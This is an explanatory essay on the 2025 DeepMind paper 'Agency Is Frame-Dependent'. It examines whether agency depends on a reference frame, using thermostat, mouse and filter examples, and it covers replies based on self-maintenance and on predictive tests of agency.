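# "Agency Is Frame-Dependent": the 2025 DeepMind paper on what counts as an agent

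## The paper's claim and the terms it uses

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and a system with this capacity is an agent. Biologists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers all use the concept, but they have no agreed way to decide which systems are agents. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer depends on a "reference frame" as well as on the system itself, so the same object can be an agent in one frame and not in another. A reference frame is a set of choices that someone must make before judging whether a system is an agent: where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting.

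"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts with a puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about whether a rock, a thermostat, and a robot are agents. Most people would say that a rock rolling down a hill is not an agent and would hesitate over a thermostat that keeps a room at a steady temperature, but it is hard to name the principle behind those reactions. If movement were enough, the rock would be an agent. If responding to the surroundings were enough, so would a metal bar that expands in the heat. Requiring a goal does not obviously help, since one can always describe the rock as having the goal of rolling down the hill.

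Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting how something will behave. From the physical stance, one works out what an object consists of and what forces act on it, then applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if this last strategy reliably and extensively predicts its behaviour.

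An obvious worry about the intentional stance is that it would count everything as having beliefs. Dennett's example of an inert object in that essay is a lectern. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and strongly wants to stay there, and the resulting prediction, that it will not move, always comes true. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy adds no predictive power, since we already knew that it would do nothing and picked its beliefs to fit. The thermostat is a slightly better candidate. Dennett is willing, half in jest, to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he calls it as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention.

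### Agents in reinforcement learning

Abel and his co-authors approach the puzzle from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward which actions to take in an environment. The learner receives an observation and takes an action, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward, and the loop repeats. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments researchers use for training, the learner gets no ready-made set of examples and has to find good behaviour from the feedback its own actions produce.

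In this field, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation or history. "Heater on below 20 degrees, off otherwise" is a policy. A reward function defines what the learner is to achieve by assigning a number to situations or actions. For example, it might give one point for every minute the room stays within a degree of 20.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complained that the field has no settled account of what an agent is, even though it is built around agents. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but not of the agent. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. Popular learning algorithms do not provide a standard model of the agent, because each is only one example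 of how an agent might work.

The existing definitions are minimal. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper by the same sixteen people, defines an agent as any function from a history of past actions and observations to probabilities over the next action. It defines an environment as any function from a history to probabilities over the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The researcher therefore decides, before the mathematics starts, that the thermostat is the agent and the room is its environment, because nothing in the formalism determines this.

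### Four conditions and a frame

For a richer account of agency Abel and colleagues turn to the philosophy of biology and cognitive science. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, had set three conditions: an agent is an individual distinct from its environment, it is an active source of what it does there, and it regulates this activity according to norms. Their full definition also mentions adaptive regulation. Abel and colleagues make adaptation a condition of its own, which gives them four:

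1. Individuality: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system originates what it does. A bird flapping its wings passes; a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not.
3. Normativity: the system has goals or norms by which its behaviour can succeed or fail.
4. Adaptivity: the system changes what it does in response to what it receives, in light of its goals.

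In this paper, a system that meets all four conditions is an agent, and any other system is not, although Abel and colleagues say that someone could develop a graded version. They don't think the exact list matters much, and they expect the need for a frame to survive any reasonable rewording. The 2009 account by Barandiaran and his co-authors requires a system to define its own boundary, whereas Abel and colleagues refer to a boundary that "we have chosen".

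The main claim of "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" is that a system's agency "depends on arbitrary commitments that we collectively call a reference frame". A frame has four parts, one for each condition. The first is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The second is a reference object for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, such as the variables of a causal model. (A causal model is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which. In a heated room, arrows might run from the temperature to the switch, from the switch to the heater, and from the heater to the temperature a moment later.) The third is a principle for telling meaningful pursuit of a goal from the trivial kind that could be attributed to a rock. The fourth is a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

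"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" leaves open how to formalize these terms. A boundary, for example, could be a cut through a graph of connected parts, or a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. But the paper does specify that, once the frame supplies a boundary, the system is an agent if it is the source of its action, has a goal, and adapts, each by the frame's own standard.

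### A thermostat under two frames

The paper illustrates the claim with a thermostat described in two frames. The table shows one version of this example, with the thermostat set to 20 degrees.

| | Narrow frame | Wide frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor and switch | Sensor, switch, heater and the person who sets the dial |
| Source of action | The device's own mechanism moves the switch | The person and the device together produce the heat |
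| Goal | Hold the room at 20 degrees | Keep the person comfortable |
| What counts as adapting | Any change of output | Only a change of the rule that links temperature to heating |

The thermostat is an agent under the narrow frame. It switches on when the room cools and off when the room warms, and each switch counts as adaptation.

Under the wide frame, whether the larger system is an agent depends on what the person does. Suppose the person set the dial last autumn and has not touched it since. The heater still goes on and off, but the rule has stayed the same all winter, so the larger system does not adapt and is not an agent. This is odd, because the larger system includes a person, and the box on the wall qualified as an agent without one. If the person feels cold one evening and turns the dial up to 22, the rule has changed in response to the room, and the larger system is an agent.

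These frames differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to see what drives the change. A reader could also fairly object that moving the boundary only changes the subject from a device to a household. A cleaner illustration of what Abel and colleagues have in mind keeps the boundary around the sensor and switch and changes only the standard for adaptation. The thermostat always gives the same output for the same input, so it adapts constantly if any change of output counts, but never if only a change of rule counts. Under the second standard it stops being an agent, even though the device and its boundary are the same.

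### Relative and arbitrary

The paper's main claim conflates two ideas that are separate in later arguments. A verdict is relative if it requires a stated frame, and arbitrary if there is no reason to prefer one frame over another. Someone can accept that verdicts about agency are relative and still deny that they are arbitrary.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang that illustrates the gap, though they use it for a different purpose. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length, so "greater" is relative. But someone who wants to know whether the stick will fit in a suitcase has a good reason to compare lengths, and that comparison has a right answer.

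Dennett holds a view like this about belief. "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free," he writes, but how well the stance predicts is objective. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar line with a formal definition of an agent. The definition depends on several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead one looks. The text denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect", since the choices belong to the description of the level under study. That is a fair defence of relativity. It shows that researchers can state their choices and hold them constant when they compare systems, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of choices to another.

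*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects frame-dependence entirely, objecting in a footnote that it makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection is strong if frames are arbitrary, but much weaker if they are only relative. A stick's length, for example, is still a fact about the stick, even though somebody had to decide to measure length.

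Abel and colleagues do not make entirely clear which sense of "arbitrary" they intend. In their main argument they also call the commitments "independent", "upstream" and "extraneous", which suggests the modest point that the system does not dictate the choice. In their closing discussion they ask how to choose an appropriate frame, and consider picking frames by their predictive or explanatory power, an idea they trace to Dennett. If such a principle held up, it would favour some frames over others, and the choice would not be arbitrary in the strong sense. They commit firmly to relativity, but give little argument for strong arbitrariness beyond the lack of an agreed principle for choosing frames.

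### What kind of paper it is

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 6 February 2025. Fifteen of its sixteen authors listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation; the other, Michael Bowling, is at Amii and the University of Alberta. The paper is a few pages long, and the authors call its definitions, claims and arguments "purely philosophical". It contains no formal definition of a frame, no proof and no experiment. The mathematical results it uses come from earlier papers.

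This fits how Abel describes his work. In a 2025 interview on the podcast TalkRL, he spoke of starting from a philosophical question and then trying to make progress on it with definitions, axioms and theorems. His model case is belief, which was a loose everyday notion until probability theory gave people a precise language for something close to it. "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" stops at the philosophical stage. It lists the next steps as a rigorous definition of a frame, a formal proof that agency depends on one, and a comparison of principles for choosing among frames. Abel and his coauthors suspect that the building blocks for the definition and the proof already exist.

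A formal sequel on frames does not seem to have come out yet. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (May 2026) still cites *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* as a preprint, and the recent entries in ML Anthology's list of Abel's publications don't include a sequel. The closest work is *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, which the same group presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It defines plasticity as the influence of a system's observations on its actions, and empowerment as the influence of its actions on later observations. The group measures both in units of information. To measure plasticity, they calculate at each step how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the present action, given the earlier actions, and add up the results. The group speculates that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero.

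They do not present this test as a theory of frames, but it requires the same kind of choices. Plasticity is a maximum over whatever set of environments the researcher picks, within a chosen stretch of time. In a fully deterministic environment it is zero for every system, so a thermostat in a room whose temperature is fully determined by what the heater has done so far has no plasticity and fails the test. If the room has unpredictable draughts, the same thermostat's plasticity rises above zero. Empowerment similarly depends on which alternative policies the researcher allows the device to follow.

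## The argument that each condition of agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* addresses each of the four conditions in turn. Abel and colleagues use a result or an example from earlier work to argue that someone has to make a choice before anyone can say whether a system meets the condition. They then combine the four conclusions into a claim about agency as a whole. The borrowed results are more technical than the paper, and some of them support weaker conclusions than the paper draws.

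### Boundaries

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick could count as part of what they act and observe with, or as an object in their surroundings.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, found the same ambiguity in programs that learn to play video games. The game produces a high-resolution screen, a pre-processing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small image to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The shrinking step can be treated as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The program runs identically either way, but an ideal player would see different images, so the optimal policy can differ. So can the optimal value function, which gives the reward an ideal player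 could expect from each situation.

Suppose two states, A and B, come up equally often. In A, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0, and in B the rewards are reversed. A filter makes the two states look alike. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the agent gets the same observation every time. Going left with probability x then earns 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) on average, which is 0.5 for every x. If the filter counts as part of the agent, the observation is the raw state, so the best policy goes left in A and right in B and earns 1.

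With the filter built in, the device earns 0.5 on either description, and Jiang notes that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary. Only the standard of comparison changes, from the best a filtered player could do to the best an unfiltered player could do. This change can matter in practice. Jiang puts a similar pair of states at the end of a longer game, in which earlier moves affect how often each state comes up. A player who can't tell the states apart should use those moves to make one state as likely as possible, then bet on it. A player who can tell them apart wins at the end whatever its earlier moves, so a filtered learner gains nothing by copying them.

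Jiang also showed how to avoid the problem in the theory of learning algorithms. In Jiang's example, two states give rewards of 1 and 0, only one action is available, and the learner's only hypothesis is that every state gives 0.5. If the filter is part of the environment, the hypothesis is exactly right and the standard theory guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the filter is part of the agent, the hypothesis is wrong in both states and the guarantee falls to −0.5, which is useless when no reward is below 0. The learner's prospects are the same in both cases, because it has only one action. Jiang's alternative requires predictions to be right on average over the situations the learner's own candidate policies would produce, rather than in every state, and it guarantees 0.5 under both boundaries.

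So a theorist can sometimes define the quantities of interest so that the boundary doesn't matter. Abel and colleagues don't discuss this half of Jiang's paper. They cite its Proposition 10, which concerns whether data can verify one of the standard assumptions, but the list of quantities that change with the boundary comes from the discussion around that proposition.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) apply the question to memory in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows a reader that they stopped there. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about what comes next. In their experiments, simple learners searched a 13-by-13 grid for a hidden goal. A learner that could see the shortest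 path marked on the ground, with 16 adjustable weights per action, collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The marked path replaced some of the memory that a designer would normally build into the learner.

These results make it hard to believe in a single correct boundary, but they do not show that moving the boundary can turn an agent into a non-agent. Abel and colleagues claim that "nearly all agents" admit many plausible boundaries, which assumes there is already an agent to draw them around. In the filter example, both descriptions include an agent, and only its best policy differs. Abel and colleagues concede that individuality may be a different kind of condition from the others, since it settles which system is under discussion, and they say their argument doesn't rest on it alone. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other three conditions.

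### Source of action

For the second condition, the paper relies on a causal test for agents from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Roughly, agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

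The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30%.

The method starts from a causal model with three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" to each, representing the rule that produces it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and the other two are the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. The experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether any others change in response. If the cheese is now on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse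 has enough trials to notice, its rule switches from going right to going left.

To test whether the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about, the experimenter cuts the link between choice and position, so that the mouse lands in the same place whatever it does. If its rule then stops responding to the cheese, the choice counts as a decision. The experimenter can also cut the link between position and getting the cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means and the cheese was the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions, including that agents choose optimally.

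By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Similarly, for most trained reinforcement learning systems, Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer learns. The discussion of boundaries lacked a case like this, in which widening the boundary changes whether the system counts as an agent.

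The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues write that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where a utility node is a variable that an agent is trying to optimise. They illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the modeller leaves out correctness instead.

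In that example the labels change from model to model, but each of the three models contains a decision, and so an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a stronger claim, that there can be an agent under one plausible choice of variables and none under another. The clearest support comes from a 2024 paper it does not cite, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*. In it, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues pointed out that nobody had defined what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse and the cheese can be modelled with or without mechanism variables. The causal model is essentially the same either way, yet the method finds an agent only when the mechanism variables are included.

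MacDermott and colleagues consider this a defect of the method and try to fix it with a measure that needs no mechanism variables. Their response points to a weakness in the argument from causal models, since a method can fail to detect an agent because the model leaves out what the method needs. They make the same point about their own measure, which also varies with the choice of variables: a lack of evidence for goal-directedness "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness". Abel and colleagues do not give the further argument needed to show that the mouse is not an agent in the second model, rather than that the method missed it.

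It is also unclear whether this test measures the right condition. Abel and colleagues want to know whether a system originates its actions or its surroundings merely push it around, and they say the causal account captures "roughly" this property. But the test checks whether a system changes its policy when the policy's effects change, which seems closer to their conditions on goals and adaptation.

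### Goals

Any system with outputs, even a rock, can be described as pursuing a goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

This difficulty has a precise form in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that gives zero everywhere, because every policy then earns a total of 0 and none does better than any other. An observer can therefore describe any system, whatever it does, as acting optimally for a reward function of zero.

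Conversely, an observer can invent a reward that equals 1 whenever the system does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 otherwise. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond it. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine a system's goal, and researchers have to add a principle for choosing among the candidate rewards. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, Ng and Russell responded by turning the choice of reward into an optimisation problem.

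*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions two other principles, simplicity and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy means assuming no more order than the evidence requires. To predict how a system would pursue a given reward, one takes all the policies that earn a certain average reward and picks the most random. The two principles can favour different rewards. Simplicity favours the zero reward, since hardly any function is simpler. Maximum entropy counts against the zero reward if the system reliably does one thing, because all policies earn the same under that reward and the most random one chooses its actions purely by chance. The choice of principle therefore decides part of the answer.

 

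But the choice need not be arbitrary. Whatever one thinks about the thermostat, there are good reasons to reject a goal that fits every possible behaviour. To avoid goals tailored to fit the behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated goals or looking only for goals about the world outside the system's own actions. Experiments also help. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse follows it, that rules out the hypothesis that the mouse simply likes going right. No such experiment can rule out the zero reward, but only because it is consistent with any behaviour and so predicts nothing.

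The zero-reward result proves that every system can be given a goal. Abel and colleagues also claim that, for nearly all systems, whether the goal is meaningful depends on an arbitrary reference point. That claim is true only if sensible principles disagree about nearly all systems, which nobody has shown.

### Adaptation

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes a 1963 note by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) give a formal version of this idea in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to define an agent that never stops learning, but any agent is, mathematically, a map from histories to probabilities over actions, and that map stays the same even while the agent is learning.

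They solve this by describing an agent as switching among simpler ones. They call a set of simpler policies a basis, and a learning rule is a function that picks one member of the basis after each history. By their Theorem 3.1, any agent in any environment has infinitely many bases that do not contain it but can reproduce its behaviour by switching among their members.

For example, a thermostat can be described using a basis of two policies, "always on" and "always off". The thermostat is neither, but choosing "always on" when the room is cold and "always off" when it is warm reproduces its behavior. Described this way, it keeps searching among policies for as long as the temperature keeps crossing the threshold. If the basis instead contains the thermostat's own rule, "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise", that rule reproduces its behavior from the start without any switching, so the thermostat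 doesn't learn relative to this basis.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites the theorem for both descriptions, but the theorem covers only the first. The "never changes" description requires a basis that contains the agent, and the theorem explicitly excludes such bases. The claim about that description is still trivially true.

More seriously, the theorem applies too broadly. For example, a heater with no sensor that stays on permanently can be described as switching at every step between two policies, one that is on at even steps and off at odd steps, and another that does the reverse. Relative to a basis of these two policies, the heater never stops searching, although it responds to nothing. Abel and colleagues say only that an agent can be understood "as if" it were searching, and the heater shows why they need that qualification.

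The group's later measure of plasticity handles this case better, giving the heater zero plasticity because nothing it receives influences what it does. Abel and colleagues proved that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, since both measure the environment's influence on the agent's actions, and likewise that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. They also proved that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension within one agent. The information that passes between agent and environment is divided between the two, so a design that favours one can limit the other.

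### From four claims to one conclusion

Once someone has chosen a system's boundary, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* counts the system as an agent if and only if it is the source of its actions, has goals and adapts. The paper argues that each of these conditions depends on a frame, and therefore concludes that agency does too.

The paper's conclusion covers "any measurement of a system's agency", but the claims leading up to it are more modest. The paper claims that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that in some cases the choice of variables determines whether a causal model contains an agent. It also claims that meaningful goals depend on a reference point for nearly all systems, and that for many systems, whether the system adapts depends on the frame. None of these claims covers every system, and the cases that support one need not support another.

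Because agency requires every condition, a system that fails one of them on every frame is not an agent on any frame, even if whether it meets the others depends on the frame. The permanently running heater is such a system. Observers can argue about its boundary and about whether it has the goal of warming the room. But Abel and colleagues count only changes that experience influences as adaptation, and the heater has none. One could include the owner who pulls the plug, but that would be a different system.

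A defender might insist that some frame makes even a rock an agent. The rock expands when the sun warms it, and one could call that adapting to reach a goal of being warm. One could also treat everything a person would do after every possible history as one fixed rule, and so deny that the person adapts. If frames like these are allowed, everything that responds to anything is an agent on some frame, and the thesis is true but not very interesting. If only reasonable frames are allowed, some things will probably count as agents on all of them, or on none.

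The universal conclusion can still hold on a weaker reading, in which anyone who measures agency must first choose a frame, whether or not another frame would give a different result. Similarly, physicists measure speed relative to a reference frame, even though light in a vacuum has the same speed in every inertial frame. On this reading the heater is not a counterexample, but the thesis is only that judgments about agency are made relative to a frame.

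The argument establishes that a system and its behaviour do not always determine whether it is an agent. One example is enough to show this. With everything else held fixed, a thermostat counts as an agent if adaptation means any change of output, but not if it requires a change of rule. Both standards are in serious use. How many other systems are like the thermostat depends on which frames are reasonable, and the paper gives no test for that.

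## Two replies: the system fixes the frame, or prediction does

Two replies to Abel and colleagues each give a reason to prefer one frame to another. On the intrinsic account, a genuine agent draws its own boundary and generates its own goals, so an observer only has to find them. On the predictive account, the right frame is the one that best predicts what the system will do.

### Systems that draw their own boundary

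The intrinsic account depends on the requirement that Abel and colleagues relaxed. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must "define its own individuality", so a boundary drawn by an observer is not enough. For example, an observer can group a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp as a "workplace", but nothing in these objects separates them from the rest of the office.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer, as living organisms do. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, a thermostat would be an individual only because, say, an engineer treats it as one. But the engineer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw the engineer's boundary, a third the second's, and so on forever.

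Their simplest case is a proto-cell, a minimal chemical system that resembles a living cell. Its reactions produce a membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Each runs down without the other. A process belongs to the cell if it depends on this network of processes, helps sustain it and would die out alone. Nutrients outside the membrane help sustain the cell but do not depend on it, so they belong to the environment. The cell also has a goal, because its network survives only under certain conditions, so events can go well or badly for it. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The cell is an agent if it also adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help it survive. A bacterium does this when it changes how its flagella rotate and so moves towards food.

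Moving around and doing a job is not enough for a robot to qualify as an agent, because its mechanical structure holds its parts together and a designer or onlooker decides what counts as success. A thermostat doesn't qualify either, because keeping the room at 20 degrees does not maintain the thermostat. But Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. They allow that self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity could provide the right kind of organisation, and they hope that engineers will eventually build artificial agents.

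This account is attractive mainly because the boundary and the goal both follow from self-maintenance, so nobody can pick one to suit the other.

The regress argument is less convincing. A frame can be a description, such as a list of variables and a standard for adaptation, and a system can fit a description that nobody has written down, just as two trees can differ in height before anyone compares them. The regress starts only if observation makes something an individual. Abel and colleagues write that "an observer first must determine which entity they are referring to", but this is a requirement for talking about a system, not for the system to exist.

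Finding self-maintenance also requires a choice of variables. The formal definition of Barandiaran and colleagues picks out a system "among a set of processes", and someone has to choose the set. If the set for a beaver contains only processes inside its body, the network ends at the skin. Including the upkeep of the dam makes the boundary less clear, because the dam decays without the beaver's repairs and helps keep the beaver alive. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether parts of the environment that recurrently depend on an agent belong to the agent, but leave the question open. They also admit that the line between regulating an interaction and merely taking part in it is "often a matter of choice for the modeler".

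Their verdicts also apply to one interaction at a time. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits but is not the agent, because its mother does the warming. A person with Parkinson's disease is also not the agent of a tremor, because the tremor serves none of the person's norms.

Barandiaran and colleagues say a finished definition of agency would let a researcher take a model with unlabelled variables and almost automatically identify the system, its norms and whether it is acting as an agent. Such a definition would be a strong answer to frame-dependence, but they acknowledge that theirs is incomplete.

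Defenders of the intrinsic account can reply that the system itself determines which variables matter. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, call this internal coarse-graining. A cell's signalling network could contain an astronomical number of different molecules, but its reactions are sensitive to only some of the differences between them, and biologists have to discover which. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual link between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. A model that leaves out temperature therefore misses something real about the bacterium.

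This is a good reason to prefer some variables to others, but it does not settle which systems are agents. Horibe and Suzuki also find internal coarse-graining in neural networks, which compress their data into fewer variables. They deny agency to current AI systems because designers set those systems' objectives, while a bacterium's goals come from maintaining itself. That is a standard for what counts as a goal, one of the four parts of a frame, and it needs its own defence. They also concede that their measures of a system's organisation are still external evaluations.

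### Three classes of information processing

Brett Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they look inside the system for an objective test. They distrust behaviour as evidence because even the best poker player can lose with bad cards. They sort systems into three classes and argue that only Class III systems can be agents, although some of these may not be. In the equations below, I is the input, R is the response, t is the time and ε is random noise.

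| Class | Equation | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | Multiplies the input by a factor α that does not depend on the input |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | Transforms the input by a fixed rule T, and may have a memory |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | Transforms the input by a rule that a second rule, G, updates after each response |

The line between Class II and Class III depends on what one calls a rule and what a state. A device might multiply its input by a number w and, after each response, lower w by a tenth of that response. If w starts at 1 and the input is always 2, the first three responses are 2, 1.6 and 1.28. If w is part of the rule, the rule keeps changing and the device is in Class III. If w is instead a stored state, the device is in Class II, because it always follows the same rule of multiplying the input by w and then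 lowering w by a tenth of the result. The same redescription works for any learner whose parameters change by a fixed rule.

Kagan and colleagues have to make this choice in their own examples. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. Its response to a given input changes over time, but they place it in Class II because the law behind its behaviour is "fixed in form". Their Class III example is a memristor with two extra quantities, a gain and a bias, that adjust to its past activity but also follow fixed equations. They put recurrent neural networks in Class III as well, although a trained one can have fixed weights and change only its internal state.

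They do find a measurable difference between the two memristors. When they simulated both with a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, while the adaptive one's rose clearly after about 30 seconds. They measured sensitivity over four-second windows and note that too long a window could average out the adaptation. One could sensibly define parameters as the quantities that change slowly and states as those that change quickly, but this convention needs a cut-off between slow and fast.

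Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, which is puzzling because bang-bang control normally means switching fully on or fully off. They give no reason for the split, but it may come from how they model the two devices. Their Class I thermostat switches on a regular signal that does not depend on the input, so it works more like a timer. They describe the bang-bang thermostat as a feedback system, in which the temperature would operate the switch. It also fits their description of Class II as an irreversible transformation, because knowing that the heater is on does not tell you whether the room is at 12 degrees or 19.

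An ordinary thermostat therefore seems to fall into Class I or Class II depending on whether the modeller includes the link from temperature to switch. They don't count it as an agent in either class, so this choice matters less than the line between Class II and Class III.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also ask for the causal mechanism by which a system starts its own actions. They object that an outside observer's interpretation can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

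### Prediction as the test

The predictive account openly relies on outside interpretation. It chooses between frames by how well they predict, which is Dennett's test. Abel and colleagues mention this option but do not develop it. The account's strength is that observers cannot choose how well a frame predicts.

Because every system can be described as having a goal, a description in terms of goals has to do better than some alternative description. Adding beliefs does not rule any system out. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that one can describe any system as acting optimally to reach a goal in the environment it supposedly believes itself to be in, and that in general there are many such descriptions.

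Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" description states directly how outputs depend on inputs, while an "agent" description states a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. Many descriptions of each kind are possible, so they take a weighted average of the probabilities that these descriptions give to the observed behaviour. Call the average A for agents and D for devices. If p is the prior probability that the system is an agent, then by Bayes' rule:

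P(agent, given the behaviour) = pA / (pA + (1 − p)D)

They set p at one half. In their tests, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for a balloon but made some mistakes.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device descriptions predicted its path much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Neither kind of description predicted a hundred random moves well, but the device descriptions did better, and "device" got a probability of 0.92.

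On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description fitted this path far better than the device descriptions if the model let agents switch goals, but worse if an agent had to keep one goal throughout.

The answer also depends on the observer's prior. Suppose the agent descriptions give some behaviour a probability of 0.08 and the device descriptions give it 0.02. An observer with an even prior gets a probability of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80 for "agent". An observer who starts with a prior of 0.1 gets 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.018), or about 0.31. The evidence favours "agent" by four to one for both observers, but only the first concludes that the system is probably an agent.

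A defender of the predictive account can fairly reply that more evidence would bring these observers together. If two more stretches of behaviour each favoured "agent" by four to one, the sceptical observer's probability would rise to about 0.88. But however much evidence they have, the observers still need to agree on what the descriptions may contain, including whether agents can switch goals. They also need a boundary for the system, and Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system".

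Allowing every computable description still requires these choices. Orseau and colleagues consider allowing them all and giving shorter ones more weight. A device description can then imitate any agent by including a program that works out the agent's best actions, so its disadvantage is at most the length of that program. Penalising slow computations increases this disadvantage but may make everything look like an agent, so they suggest giving agent descriptions less weight.

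MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between "agent" and "device" with a score. In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. They find the most random behaviour that achieves each success rate, then pick the rate whose behaviour best predicts the mouse's, which here is 80%.

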